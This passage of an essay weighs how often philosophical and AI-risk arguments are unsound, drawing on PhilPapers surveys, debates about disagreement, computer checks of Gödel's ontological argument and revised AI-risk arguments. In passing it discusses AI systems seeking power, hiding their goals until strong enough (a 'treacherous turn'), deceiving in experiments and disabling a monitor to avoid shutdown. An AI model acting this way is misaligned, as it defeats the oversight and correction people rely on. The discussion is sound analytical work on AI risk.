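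Someone who counted published criticisms as errors would mark the standard argument as flawed, because Müller and Cannon criticized it in the journal *Ratio*, but a reader convinced by Häggström's reply would mark it as sound. Müller and Cannon themselves write that they "could well be wrong somewhere", and neither side has anything as decisive as a counterexample in mathematics.

An error rate could depend heavily on who judges the arguments. If critics had reported serious flaws in 60 of 100 AI risk arguments, and defenders had disputed 45 of those reports, the error rate would be 60% counting every published criticism and 15% counting only the undisputed ones. If the risk is 1% when an argument is flawed, a stated risk of 5% would fall to 2.6% with the first error rate and 4.4% with the second. Neither count is reliable, because critics may be wrong, defenders may dispute real errors,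 and many flawed arguments never receive criticism.

### The objection that long arguments usually fail

A simpler objection counts an argument's steps, which doesn't require a judge. If an argument has 20 steps, each 95% likely given the earlier ones, the chance that all of them are true is only 36%. AI risk arguments often have many steps, so perhaps they usually fail. The arithmetic is correct if every step is necessary, but people can split any prediction into as many steps as they like.

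For example, a bridge has to stand on each of 365 days to last another year. The number of days is no reason to expect a collapse, because a bridge that has stood for the first 100 days will almost certainly stand on the next one. Similarly, if a reader split Carlsmith's third premise, which he puts at 40%, into two steps of about 63% each, the product would still be 40%. The estimate would fall only if the reader gave the smaller steps probabilities that were too low.

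Splitting a conclusion into many steps does not show that it is improbable. The conclusion that humanity will lose control of AI can be split up, but so can the conclusion that humanity will keep control, which might require developers to give AI suitable goals, testers to notice when developers fail, and governments to stop reckless companies. These two conclusions cannot both be improbable, because one of them must be true.

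Long lists of steps also tend to include some that aren't necessary. A sceptic might require that today's AI methods lead to superhuman AI, but a different method could lead there instead. Suppose that a step has a 60% chance of being true, and that in half of the cases where it is false the catastrophe can happen by another route. The sceptic should then multiply by 80% instead of 60%. Over five such steps, this raises the resulting probability from 8% to 33%.

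An argument's length can still matter, because each extra step is another place to make a mistake, as in the 30-step safety analysis for the RHIC accelerator. But some steps are much riskier than others. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes about 15,000 pages, and Axiom's computer-checked version in October 2026 confirmed the theorem, although the published arguments contained errors. The argument that Müller and Cannon dispute has only two premises, and philosophers still disagree about whether it is valid.

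## How much philosophers disagree, and the error rate this implies

Errors in philosophy are hard to count because critics and defenders of a conceptual argument often can't agree on whether it contains one. Disagreement is easier to count, and if philosophers give incompatible answers to the same question, some of them must be wrong. A survey can therefore show the minimum number who are wrong, but not which ones.

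### The PhilPapers surveys

The best-known survey of philosophers' views took place in November 2009. *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, by Bourget and Chalmers, reports that 931 of the 1,974 philosophers in the target group responded, or 47%. The group came from 99 leading departments in North America, Europe and Australasia, most of which specialise in analytic philosophy, the dominant style in English-speaking universities. Another 2,295 people took part, including students and philosophers from other departments, but the main results in *What do philosophers believe?* (2013) cover only the target group. Each of the 30 questions had two to four answers. Respondents could accept an answer, lean toward it, or give some other response, such as that they didn't know the issue or that the question was too unclear.

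Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020 with 100 questions and a much broader target group of 7,685 philosophers, of whom 1,785 (23%) completed it. To measure change, they compared the 2009 results with those from 100 similar departments in 2020, where 648 of 2,407 philosophers (27%) responded. The table shows both sets of results for six questions. The percentages include people who accepted an answer or leaned toward it, and the rest gave some other response.

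| Question | Answers in 2009 | Answers in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world, and can we know about it? | Yes 82%, we can't know 5%, reality is mental 4% | 83%, 4%, 4% |
| Does God exist? | No 73%, yes 15% | 74%, 13% |
| Is free will compatible with determinism? | Yes 59%, no but we have free will 14%, we have no free will 12% | 63%, 13%, 10% |
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 57%, no 27% | 57%, 26% |
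| Do abstract objects such as numbers exist? | Yes 39%, no 38% | 37%, 37% |
| What is the basis of ethics? | Duties 26%, consequences 24%, virtues 18% | 23%, 21%, 18% |

In 2009, the external world was the only question on which more than 80% of respondents chose the same answer. Three other views had more than 70% support: atheism, the existence of knowledge that doesn't depend on experience, and scientific realism, roughly the view that successful scientific theories describe the world as it is. On 23 of the 30 questions, the leading answer had less than 60% support. Respondents also agreed strongly on a few of the questions added in 2020. About 82% of the philosophers who answered thought abortion in the first trimester is permissible, 75% thought capital punishment is impermissible, and 82% denied that any AI system of the time was conscious.

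Opinions changed little in the eleven years between the surveys. Support for classical logic fell from 52% to 40%, one of the larger shifts, but support for non-classical logic rose by less than two points, and most of the difference went to other responses. Support for the view that the word "know" has the same standards in every context fell from 31% to 21%. Among philosophers who took both surveys, most of the shifts were under two percentage points. These are net figures, in which two people who swapped sides cancel out, so individuals may have changed their minds more often than the totals suggest.

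The survey's results also depend somewhat on the order of its questions. One question was whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, and another was whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop it. Among respondents who took a side on diverting the trolley, either 78% or 89% would divert it, depending on which question came first. Bourget and Chalmers checked every other pair of questions and found only one other effect of comparable strength, so question order probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement.

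### Comparison with the hard sciences

Physicists and mathematicians also disagree about open questions, but they often settle them eventually. Chalmers (2014), in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, argues that philosophers have done so much less often. His thesis is that agreement on the true answers to the big questions of philosophy has grown less than agreement in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology over the same period. These big questions include how the mind relates to the body and what the basic principles of morality are.

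A proper test of this would need surveys of philosophers from 1809 or 1909 and matching surveys of scientists. These don't exist, so Chalmers compares two famous lists. Mathematicians had clearly solved about ten of David Hilbert's 23 problems from 1900 by 2014, and partly solved another seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). The comparison is a little unfair, because Hilbert was choosing targets for research and Russell was introducing beginners to questions that were already ancient. But the gap is so large that fairer lists would probably show one too.

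In *Quam dilecta*, Peter van Inwagen makes the stronger claim that philosophers "do not agree about anything to speak of", even when they are equally intelligent and know all the same arguments. In a 2004 passage that Chalmers quotes, he concedes that the frontier of particle physics looks much the same. But he says that physics has a large body of settled theory behind its frontier, while the cutting edge of philosophy "is pretty much the whole of it". He allows that philosophers agree on some negative claims, such as that knowledge is not simply justified true belief.

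The surveys partly contradict him. Scientific realism, a positive claim, has about 75% support, although that would be low for a settled theory in physics. Philosophers also agree less than he thought on his example of a negative claim, that knowledge is not justified true belief. In 2020, 24% of those who answered that question favoured the view that it is. Philosophers are also less pessimistic about their subject than he is. Only 4% said in 2020 that philosophy makes no progress, while 47% said it makes a little and 42% a lot.

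Chalmers attributes the lack of convergence to the premises philosophers have to use. Mathematicians start from axioms and scientists from observations that nearly everyone in the field accepts. A philosophical argument for a big conclusion almost always needs some further premise, which an opponent can reject without giving up much. Opponents then refine their position to avoid the argument, and the disagreement continues in a more sophisticated form. The argument may still be a good one, since the premise they rejected may be true.

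### The minimum share of false beliefs

Suppose 40% of philosophers hold one theory, 35% hold a second and 25% hold a third, and at most one of the theories can be true. If the first theory is true, the other 60% are wrong. The share who are wrong is 65% if the second is true, 75% if the third is true, and 100% if all three are false. At least 60% of these philosophers therefore hold a false theory. In general, the minimum error rate is 100% minus the share who hold the most popular answer.

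The same calculation works for the surveys if it leaves out everyone who gave some other response. At the comparable departments in 2020, at least 9% of the remaining respondents were wrong about the external world, 31% about whether the mind is physical, 50% about abstract objects and 64% about the basis of ethics. Across all 30 questions in 2009, the minimum share who were wrong averages about 35%.

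The true figure would be as low as 35% only if the most popular answer were always right, which the survey gives good reason to doubt. Among philosophers of religion who took a side in 2020, 78% believed in God, compared with 17% of other philosophers. If the majority in each group were right, only 22% of the specialists and 17% of the non-specialists would be wrong. But the two majorities contradict each other, so either 78% of the specialists or 83% of the non-specialists must be wrong. We can't infer from the specialists' expertise that they are the ones who are right, because people who already believe in God may be more likely to specialise in the philosophy of religion.

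The minimum also depends on how finely a survey divides a question. It can't exceed 50% for a yes-or-no question, but it is 90% for a question with ten equally popular answers. Philosophers who base ethics on consequences disagree about which consequences are good. If the survey had listed their views separately, the minimum for ethics would probably have risen without anyone changing their mind. The minimum falls if rejecting a theory also counts as a belief. In the example with three theories, suppose the most popular one is true, so 60 of the 100 philosophers are mistaken. Each of them wrongly accepts one theory and wrongly rejects the true one, but rightly rejects the third. That makes 120 false beliefs out of 300, or 40% rather than 60%.

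Calling these philosophers wrong can also be a bit harsh. In 2009, 63% of those who picked one of the three bases for ethics only leaned toward it. Someone who thinks a theory is 55% likely to be true already accepts a 45% chance of being wrong.

Some of the answers may not exclude each other. A person could reasonably think that duties, consequences and virtues all matter in ethics, and when the 2020 survey made it easier to choose several answers, 15% of those who answered the ethics question did. Other disputes may be partly about words, as Chalmers thinks many debates over free will are. If two philosophers mean different things by "free will", both can be right, and the minimum error rate for that pair is zero. Chalmers also has some sympathy for the view that ethics has no objective truths. If that view is correct, it is unclear whether the 64% minimum for ethics measures anything.

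### The minimum share of unsound arguments

A similar calculation works for arguments. A sound argument has a true conclusion, and a claim and its denial can't both be true. So if one argument supports a claim and another supports its denial, at most one of them is sound. A literature made up entirely of such pairs has an error rate of at least 50%. The rate could be much higher, because both arguments in a pair can be unsound.

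Criticism also produces pairs of incompatible arguments. For example, Müller and Cannon's criticism of the standard AI risk argument and Häggström's reply to it can't both be sound, even if a reader can't tell which one fails.

The 50% minimum applies only if each side has the same number of arguments. If 80 arguments support a claim and 20 oppose it, the minimum is 20%, which is the error rate if the claim is true and all 80 supporting arguments are sound. Many philosophical arguments also have no opposite. Some only show that one view commits its holders to another, and people on both sides can accept that. If half the arguments in a literature come in opposed pairs, the minimum for the whole literature is 25%, but nobody has counted how many do.

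We can't infer the share of unsound arguments from the share of false beliefs. A person can hold a true view for a bad reason, so a profession could agree on the truth while every argument for it was unsound. Unsound arguments can also be rarer than false beliefs. If 60 of 100 philosophers held a false theory because of the same bad argument, and the other 40 had ten sound arguments for the true one, 60% of the philosophers would be wrong but only one argument in eleven would be unsound.

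The 50% minimum also assumes that a sound argument guarantees its conclusion. Two arguments that only make their conclusions probable can support opposite conclusions without either being faulty. For example, someone who has seen only dark clouds might put the chance of rain at 70%, and someone who has seen only a high barometer reading might put it at 20%. Both estimates can be correct given the evidence each person has, and either person would make a mistake only by ignoring some of that evidence. Similarly, an argument that AI systems will tend to seek power and an argument that developers will catch the dangerous ones could both be good, and a reader would have to combine them.

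An error rate of 50% is probably too high for Carlsmith's estimate, because it counts false premises, which his six probabilities already allow for. Disagreement among philosophers doesn't let us separately estimate how often arguments have other flaws, such as a missing step.

### Brennan's argument about the outsider

Disagreement might also give a newcomer a reason not to trust philosophical arguments at all. In *Scepticism about Philosophy*, Brennan (2010) imagines a person with no philosophical opinions who wants true ones and wants equally to avoid false ones. He argues that this person has no good reason to take up philosophy to find the truth.

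His main example is a field with ten rival theories of the mind, each accepted by a tenth of philosophers. He assumes, optimistically, that one of the theories is true. He also assumes that the philosophers are epistemic peers, meaning that they are equally careful and unbiased and have the same evidence. The outsider can see that everyone who studies the subject comes to accept one of the ten theories. She can't tell which philosophers are right, and she has no reason to think she would do better than they did. If she studied the subject, her chance of accepting the true theory would therefore be about 10%.

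Brennan says that a person should study philosophy for the sake of truth only if her chance of reaching a true belief is above 50%. This follows from caring equally about gaining truth and avoiding error. If a true belief scores 1 point, a false belief scores −1 and having no opinion scores 0, a 10% chance of being right gives her an average score of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so she does better by staying undecided. Even if studying philosophy doubled her chance of being right, from 5% to 10%, she would still be far below the threshold. Philosophers would have to refute nine of the ten theories to raise her chance above 50%, because with two equally popular theories left it would be exactly 50%.

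Brennan compares her to one of a crowd of passengers who all want to go to São Paulo but board flights from Dallas at random. A few hundred will get there, and most will land somewhere else. Philosophers are worse off than the passengers because they don't know when they have reached the right answer.

Brennan's conclusion applies only to outsiders. He separates it from insider scepticism, the view that philosophers themselves should give up their opinions. He grants for the sake of argument that two peers can disagree and both be justified, but this doesn't help an outsider who wants true beliefs. *Reliabilism in Philosophy* (Goldberg 2009) examines a related problem for insiders. Three claims each seem defensible but can't all be true: that justified beliefs must come from a reliable process, that beliefs about contested philosophical questions don't, and that some of those beliefs are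 justified anyway.

Brennan's argument is weakest where he infers the outsider's chances of being right from the spread of opinion among philosophers. He assumes that she will pick up a theory at random, or in proportion to its support among her peers, and he admits that real people don't do this. A Christian newcomer and an atheist one will tend to adopt different theories, and so will students at Harvard and at the Australian National University. He uses randomness as a substitute because nobody has a good account of how philosophers come to their beliefs.

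The example of ten equal theories is also more extreme than most of the survey results. In 2009, more than half of all respondents chose the same answer on 14 of the 30 questions. An outsider who ended up with a randomly chosen respondent's opinion would pass Brennan's test on those 14 wherever the majority was right, but would fail it on the other 16, including the one about ethics. Critics have also questioned the test itself. Seipel, in *Philosophy, Famine Relief, and the Sceptical Challenge from Disagreement*, thinks human reasoning may be unable to meet its standard, and *unreliable philosophy* (2012) asks whether philosophy as a whole is the right reference class.

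Unlike Brennan's outsider, a reader of a risk report doesn't have to accept or reject a theory. If one of ten equally credible theories implied a 50% chance of catastrophe and the other nine implied none, the outsider would decline to believe any of them, but the reader would still face a 5% risk.

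## Whether disagreement shows that conceptual arguments are unreliable

Brennan treats disagreement among philosophers as evidence that their methods rarely lead to the truth. If he is right, AI risk arguments probably have the same problem, because many of the people who make them are philosophers or use the same methods. Defenders of philosophy reply that surveys of philosophers use the wrong questions, that these surveys mix reliable work with unreliable work, or that the sceptic's argument is itself philosophy and so is unreliable if philosophy is.

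### Settled questions leave philosophy

Bertrand Russell thought philosophy looks less successful than it is because its successes are counted as part of other fields. *Hidden philosophical progress* quotes him as writing that a subject "ceases to be called philosophy" as soon as definite knowledge of it becomes possible. Astronomy was once part of philosophy, and Newton put "natural philosophy" in the title of his major work on physics.

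Suppose philosophers start with 100 questions and eventually settle 60 of them correctly, which then become part of science. If half of philosophers are wrong about each of the other 40, a survey of philosophy will find an error rate of 50%, although the rate across all 100 questions is only 20%. Survey designers probably add to this effect by choosing questions that philosophers still dispute, since few people would read a survey of questions with obvious answers.

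In *David Chalmers argument junkie*, an interview in The Philosophers' Magazine, Chalmers agrees that it is a kind of progress when whole subjects leave philosophy. But he adds that what remains "isn't dross". The remaining questions include many that people most wanted to answer in the first place.

The selection reply has a bigger weakness as evidence about error rates. Scientists settled most of the departed questions with measurements, and the answers often contradicted what philosophers had argued. For centuries philosophers argued that the planets had to move in circles, but Kepler found from observations that they move in ellipses. In the example with 100 questions, the 20% describes what people believe after the science arrived. The earlier conceptual arguments could have been wrong half the time or more. Most AI risk arguments belong to that earlier stage, because they were written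 before anyone could observe the systems they describe.

### Agreement on smaller results

Scientists also disagree about their biggest questions. Olson, in *Epistemic progress despite systematic disagreement*, points out that biologists have no accepted account of how life began, and that physicists' best theory of gravity is inconsistent with quantum mechanics. Nobody concludes from this that biology and physics have made no progress. Olson thinks philosophers make progress in a similar way, by agreeing on smaller results, such as refutations, distinctions and conditional claims ("if this is true, then so is that"), while the large questions stay open.

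The best-known refutation concerns the definition of knowledge. On a traditional analysis, a person knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they have a good justification for believing it. In 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to this analysis. Olson uses a similar case that Russell had described in 1948. Someone checks the time on a clock that has been reliable for years but stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Their belief about the time is well justified, but it is true only by luck, so most people say it isn't knowledge.

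Gettier needed only one convincing case to refute the analysis, because it was supposed to cover every case. But his counterexample doesn't show what knowledge is. Philosophers have proposed many extra conditions to rule out lucky beliefs, and none has won general agreement.

Even this small result has less support than its reputation suggests. Olson writes that expert epistemologists accept it with very few exceptions, yet a sizeable minority in the 2020 survey still favoured the traditional analysis. Many of them were not specialists, so Olson could still be right about the experts. Olson also says that few if any epistemologists defend the contextualist account, on which the standards for knowledge vary with the context. This is less convincing, because in both surveys only a minority held that the standards don't vary. People who work in a field can evidently misjudge how much their colleagues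 agree.

Small results also don't automatically add up to large ones. According to *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), philosophers have divided the big questions into ever smaller and more technical ones, as if they meant to rely on each other's findings. But many doubt that anyone should settle a philosophical question by trusting an expert. If each philosopher has to check every step personally, dividing the work achieves much less than it does in science.

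This reply helps defend parts of an AI risk argument. Tarsney's theorem is a conditional claim, roughly that if an agent maximises utility and can gain near-absolute power, it will usually want that power. Philosophers are more likely to be right about a claim like this than about whether future AI systems will be such agents. The reply also helps critics, because "this argument has a gap" is a modest claim. But some modest claims are still disputed, such as Müller and Cannon's charge that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses.

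### Narrower classes and the problem of placing oneself

Philosophy includes symbolic logic, the ethics of abortion and the study of consciousness, so an average error rate for the whole field may be a poor guide to the rate in any one of these areas. Some groups of philosophers also agree with each other much more than philosophers as a whole do, and one of those groups might be using a method that works. On this view, a reader should look for the error rate of a particular method or school.

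Members of a group can't easily tell whether theirs is the reliable one. Philosophers whose views are mostly false may have read the same books as those whose views are mostly true, argue just as carefully, and find their own views just as convincing. If ten schools all contradict each other, at least nine are wrong, but the members of every school may be reassured by the agreement within it.

Psychologists have found that people are poor judges of evidence about their own opinions. Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, describes a 1979 experiment in which Charles Lord and colleagues gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two invented studies. One suggested that the death penalty deters murder, and the other that it doesn't. Each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing. In later experiments, usually on university students,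 more intelligent participants showed this bias about as much as the others. Philosophers are unlikely to be an exception. Smith quotes Chalmers's admission that philosophers sometimes start by rejecting a conclusion and work backwards to see which premise they have to deny.

Olson replies that the possibility that we are unreliable is a reason for humility, but not for giving up every philosophical belief. Everyone in the dispute might be unreliable, so this possibility doesn't favour either side. Someone with a new argument that nobody has answered can reasonably keep believing its conclusion. Olson gives the example of Einstein, who continued to accept special relativity when leading physicists rejected it, because he had good answers to their objections.

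Einstein is a misleading example because we now know that he was right. Many people have defended a new theory against all their colleagues, answered every objection to their own satisfaction, and been wrong. Physicists could also test relativity, whereas a philosopher who stands firm may never find out who was right. Olson shows that standing firm can be reasonable, but estimating an error rate requires knowing how often people who do so are right.

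A reader who wants a narrower class should therefore choose it by features that an opponent could also check, such as whether the work contains proofs or whether its authors' earlier predictions came true. Someone who puts AI risk arguments in a reliable class because they seem convincing, or with science fiction because they seem absurd, is mistakenly relying on the same judgment whose reliability is in question.

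### The sceptic's argument applied to itself

Philosophers who doubt that philosophy is reliable usually defend that doubt with philosophical arguments. *Disagreement, Self-Refutation and the Minority Report of the Meta-Skeptics* (Paár 2015) considers the principle that people should suspend judgment whenever equally well-placed people disagree. Equally well-placed philosophers disagree about that principle, so anyone who follows it should suspend judgment about it too. This follows from the disagreement alone, whether or not the principle counts as philosophy.

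Brennan answers that philosophical methods might be reliable on only the few issues his argument depends on, such as probability and the notion of a peer. Paár objects that any philosopher could claim the same exemption for a favourite theory. Brennan's argument also depends on more than he lists, including views about what philosophy is for and how to weigh finding truth against avoiding error, and philosophers disagree about both. But Seipel thinks that even if the exemption is arbitrary, pointing this out is an extremely weak defence of philosophy.

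Another sceptic, Bryan Frances, suspends judgment about whether the principle is true but still uses it as a rule of thumb. Paár replies that other philosophers reject it even as a rule of thumb, so Frances is still taking a side in a disagreement among peers. If Frances may do this, others may keep their own disputed beliefs.

Paár's objection works well against a sceptic who says that everyone must suspend judgment, but less well against one who only wants to raise the estimated error rate. Suppose a reader thinks that 80% of philosophical arguments are unsound if the sceptic's argument is sound, and 20% if it isn't. Suppose the reader also gives the sceptic's argument the same error rate as any other philosophical argument. The only rate that fits both assumptions is 50%, because the sceptic's argument then has an even chance of being sound, and the average of 80% and 20% is 50%. Applying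 the sceptic's argument to itself therefore lowers the estimated error rate from 80% to 50%, which is still much higher than 20%.

### Whether agreement would indicate truth

Critics of philosophy usually assume that agreement would be a good sign. Smith tests this assumption with a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, which applies to a group voting on a question with two possible answers. If the members judge independently and each has a better than even chance of being right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each voter is right 40% of the time.

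Smith thinks philosophers are independent enough for the theorem, because they form their own views even though they read each other's work. The problem is their chance of being right. If people tend to finish an inquiry with the view they started with, the group does well only when most of its members were right to begin with, which nobody can check without already knowing the answer.

Prior opinions should matter most for questions that are practical or have wide implications, such as whether God exists or what governments should do. People rarely arrive at university with strong feelings about the rules of modal logic, though they can develop such feelings quickly. Smith cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who observed that most of his generation at Oxford believed in a sharp distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone and all other true statements, while those who studied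 at Harvard mostly didn't.

Smith concludes that for any given philosophical question, agreement provides no reason to believe the popular answer. This is a little too strong. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that philosophers are each right 60% of the time on a question, and a 40% chance that they are each right only 40% of the time. If the reader had no view about the answer and then learned that three-fifths of philosophers agree on one, that answer would be about 60% likely to be true, so the agreement is weak evidence for it. Surveying more philosophers would hardly change this, because the doubt is about how reliable the whole group is.

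Smith's argument doesn't make philosophy look more reliable, because disagreement still guarantees a minimum error rate. Agreement only lowers that minimum. If most philosophers can easily be wrong about the same thing, the real error rate could be far above the minimum that a survey implies.

Many people who study AI risk chose the subject because they already found the arguments persuasive, and many who dismiss the arguments never looked at them closely because they found them unpersuasive from the start. Agreement within either group is therefore also weak evidence about who is right.

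### Arguments that look primitive fifty years later

Reading old work is a more direct way to estimate how often philosophical arguments fail. In *The Unfortunate Consequences of Progress in Philosophy*, Frances recommends opening journals from fifty to a hundred years ago at random and reading the ordinary articles instead of the classics. On topics that have since advanced a lot, such as vague words and consciousness, he finds that the work often looks "almost primitive" and that the large majority of the main arguments have serious flaws. For instance, an author may rely on a premise without realising that there are strong reasons to doubt it, or use a premise that is plausible in one sense but supports the conclusion only in another.

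Frances thinks that most philosophical topics will probably go through another such advance in the next fifty years or so, and that today's average philosopher is not much better than earlier ones at avoiding these flaws. Arguments are more rigorous now, but he thinks this mainly prevents muddled arguments and invalid steps, and does less to prevent ambiguous words or premises that only later generations will question. He concludes that authors should usually suspend judgment about the conclusions of their own arguments, unless they have much better reasons from elsewhere to believe them. He exempts formal proofs of logical truths and modest claims that somebody else's argument has a particular flaw.

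This evidence is suggestive but thin. Frances relies on his own reading, and says that a proper test would pick about 100 old articles at random and check whether the vast majority are flawed. Nobody has done this. He also admits that his argument is a typical piece of philosophy on a topic that will probably advance, so it may have the same flaws.

Frances's standard is also stricter than the one an error rate requires. He counts an argument as flawed if it relies on a premise that later philosophers find highly contentious, even if the premise is true. Suppose 90 out of 100 old articles are flawed by his standard, but in 40 of those 90 the only flaw is a disputed premise that is true. Then 50% of the arguments would be unsound, not 90%.

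AI risk arguments belong to a young field whose subject is changing fast, so both the arguments and the replies to them may look dated in much less than fifty years. Frances's reasoning applies to both, so it doesn't favor whichever side wrote most recently.

### What computers found in Gödel's argument for God

A computer can check some philosophical arguments directly. The most famous case is the logician Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God, which he wrote in a formal language for reasoning about possibility and necessity. Gödel showed Dana Scott a sketch of it in 1970, and Scott soon presented a slightly modified version at a seminar (Benzmüller and Scott, 2025, *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's variants of the ontological argument*). Philosophers discussed the argument for four decades before a program called Leo-II found, in 2013, that the axioms in Gödel's own manuscript contradict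 each other (Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*).

The mistake was in a definition. Gödel calls a property an essence of a thing if having that property guarantees having every other property the thing has. The contradiction then follows in a few steps:

1. Nothing can have the property of being different from itself. There can therefore be no case of something that has this property but lacks another, so it trivially guarantees every property.
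2. By Gödel's definition, this impossible property is therefore an essence of everything.
3. Gödel says that a thing exists necessarily if, for each of its essences, something must have that essence. His axioms imply that there could be a thing that exists necessarily.
4. If there were such a thing, something would have to be different from itself, which is impossible.

Scott's version avoids the contradiction by adding that a thing must actually have its own essence. Nothing has the impossible property, so that property is no longer an essence of anything. Proof-checking programs have confirmed that Scott's conclusion follows from his premises (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, *Computer Science and Metaphysics*, 2019). The flaw was fatal to the argument in Gödel's manuscript but easy to repair. Philosophers' failure to notice it is also more excusable because many of them knew the argument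 from Scott's version.

The philosopher Jordan Sobel noticed another problem with Scott's version, which the programs quickly confirmed. Its premises imply that everything true is necessarily true, so nothing could have happened differently. Anyone who thinks they could have had something else for breakfast must reject at least one premise. So although the argument is valid, most people have a reason to think it unsound. C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting each changed the premises or definitions to avoid this result, and computers confirmed that the new versions are valid too. A person still has to decide whether the new premises are true, and whether Gödel's idea of a "positive" property makes sense.

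Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, says a program can establish which axioms an argument uses, whether they are consistent, and whether they have the unwelcome consequence that Sobel found. He turned the steps of the different versions into 294 theorems for automatic provers. Between them, six programs proved 227 of these within ten seconds each. They proved none of the 35 statements that the earlier study had refuted.

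Computers have found mistakes in other philosophical work too. Kirchner and colleagues mention a false theorem about Plato's Forms, which a published paper had left to its readers as an exercise, and a paradox that could arise in a theory of abstract objects. In a reconstruction of Anselm's medieval argument for God, a program found that one of the three premises proved the conclusion by itself. These cases don't provide an error rate, because nobody has checked a random sample. Researchers chose arguments that were interesting and easy to write in a formal language.

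An AI risk argument could pass such a check and still be wrong. Thorstad accepts the mathematics of the power-seeking theorem and objects only to what people infer from it about real AI. But writing an argument in a formal language requires choosing one definition for each word, which could expose an ambiguity like the one Müller and Cannon allege.

### What AI risk arguments share with philosophy

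Smith gives two reasons why scientists overcome their biases more often than philosophers do. Scientists usually agree on what would count as evidence, and they can collect data that eventually become too hard to explain away. Philosophers seldom have either advantage. In chemistry, for example, eighteenth-century researchers believed that burning objects release a substance called phlogiston. Some of them revised the theory repeatedly to fit new experiments, but chemists had abandoned it by the early 1800s.

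Some AI risk arguments are like philosophy in both respects. Whether an AI system has goals depends partly on what a goal is. Two readers can agree on every word a system produced in an experiment and still disagree about whether its deception is evidence of a hidden goal or an imitation of stories about deceptive AI. Other claims are closer to science, because people can observe how systems behave and how much damage they do. Carlsmith's six premises include both kinds of claim.

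| Carlsmith's premise | What depends on concepts or values | What events can test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become possible and affordable | What counts as planning and strategic awareness | What the systems can do, and at what price |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | Very little | What companies build and customers buy |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive but dangerous ones | What counts as seeking power | How often developers' methods fail |
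| 4. Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | Whether power-seeking caused the damage | The size of the damage |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | What counts as losing power | Little, until it is too late |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | How good a future without human control could be | Almost nothing |

Premise 6 is the most philosophical premise, but it has a limited effect on the estimate. If Carlsmith had given it 50% instead of 95%, his estimate would have fallen from 5.1% to 2.7%. A confusion in premise 3 could matter much more, because the two premises after it also depend on what it means for an AI to seek power.

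An author can avoid some of these disputes by describing behaviour instead of goals. People may disagree about whether a system "will want to survive" because they disagree about what it means for a machine to want something. Even with different theories of agency, they could together test the claim that the system "will disable its monitor in at least 1% of trials in which it learns that it is about to be shut down". This narrower claim is easier to settle, but it covers only the systems and situations in the trials. The author still needs a general principle about how behaviour changes as capability grows to draw conclusions about much more capable systems.

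## AI risk arguments that were revised or withdrawn

Some writers have publicly changed their minds about their AI risk arguments, although no journal retracts such arguments. A writer may admit an error, replace a premise but keep the conclusion, change a number, or deny an error that critics allege. Only an admitted error closely resembles a retraction, and even that can be hard to classify.

### Two admitted errors

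In the late 1990s Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted people to build superintelligent AI as quickly as possible. He reasoned that if anything is objectively worth doing, a sufficiently intelligent mind will discover it and do it. He gave up this argument in the early 2000s and later told readers of his website to treat anything he had written in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. In 2008 he published a series of essays about how he had gone wrong.

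This was a serious error, but it was in a reassuring argument. Yudkowsky had relied on much the same assumption that Häggström considers, and when he stopped believing it, he became much more worried about AI. The error is therefore part of Yudkowsky's record of reasoning about AI, but it doesn't count as an error in an AI risk argument.

Alexander Turner, whose theorem suggests that optimal agents tend to seek power, wrote in March 2024 that he had misdirected thousands of hours proving such theorems. He blamed a common mistake about reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards an AI system for good results. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a well-known early book on AI risk, Bostrom wrote that this method typically creates a system that seeks to maximise its reward. Turner objects that reward mainly controls how strongly the training process adjusts the system after each action,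 so the system may learn to do whatever earned reward in the past without caring about reward. He concedes that people are some evidence for Bostrom's view, since human brains also learn by reinforcement and people often care about something close to their own reward.

The proof of Turner's theorem is still correct, but he was wrong about what the theorem shows, and a referee who checked only the mathematics would have missed the mistake. He kept some of his worries about AI, including that people will turn AI systems into agents and give them large projects, and that governments will misuse them. He gave up the narrower claim that making language models larger and training them lightly on human feedback is enough to produce a system that schemes.

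### The sudden jump in ability

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom assumed that AI would probably become superintelligent through a sudden jump in ability. In 2019 Tom Adamczewski, who had studied the question at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, showed how much of the book depends on this assumption. A single AI system could take over the world only if it got far ahead of every rival. People could not make AI safe by trial and error if the first dangerous system was already too strong to stop. A sudden jump would also make it easier for an AI to hide its goals until it is strong enough to act on them, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn. If ability grows gradually, weaker systems should try this earlier and get caught.

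By 2019 some prominent researchers no longer relied on a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued that companies might deploy misaligned AI throughout the economy, and human values would then slowly lose influence. This could happen even if no AI system was far ahead of the others, as long as AI was far ahead of people. Other writers worried that AI would help malicious people, make war between great powers more likely, or force everyone to sacrifice their values to stay competitive. Adamczewski notes that the newer arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's and that these other risks would rarely be existential. Christiano and Grace seemed undecided about whether even their own scenario was existential, so the conclusion had become weaker too.

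One reader of Adamczewski's work was not satisfied with the obvious reply to the gradual scenario, that people would fix misaligned AI while it was still weak. The reader thought an early system might be hard to fix but behave well enough to be useful, so companies might keep using it.

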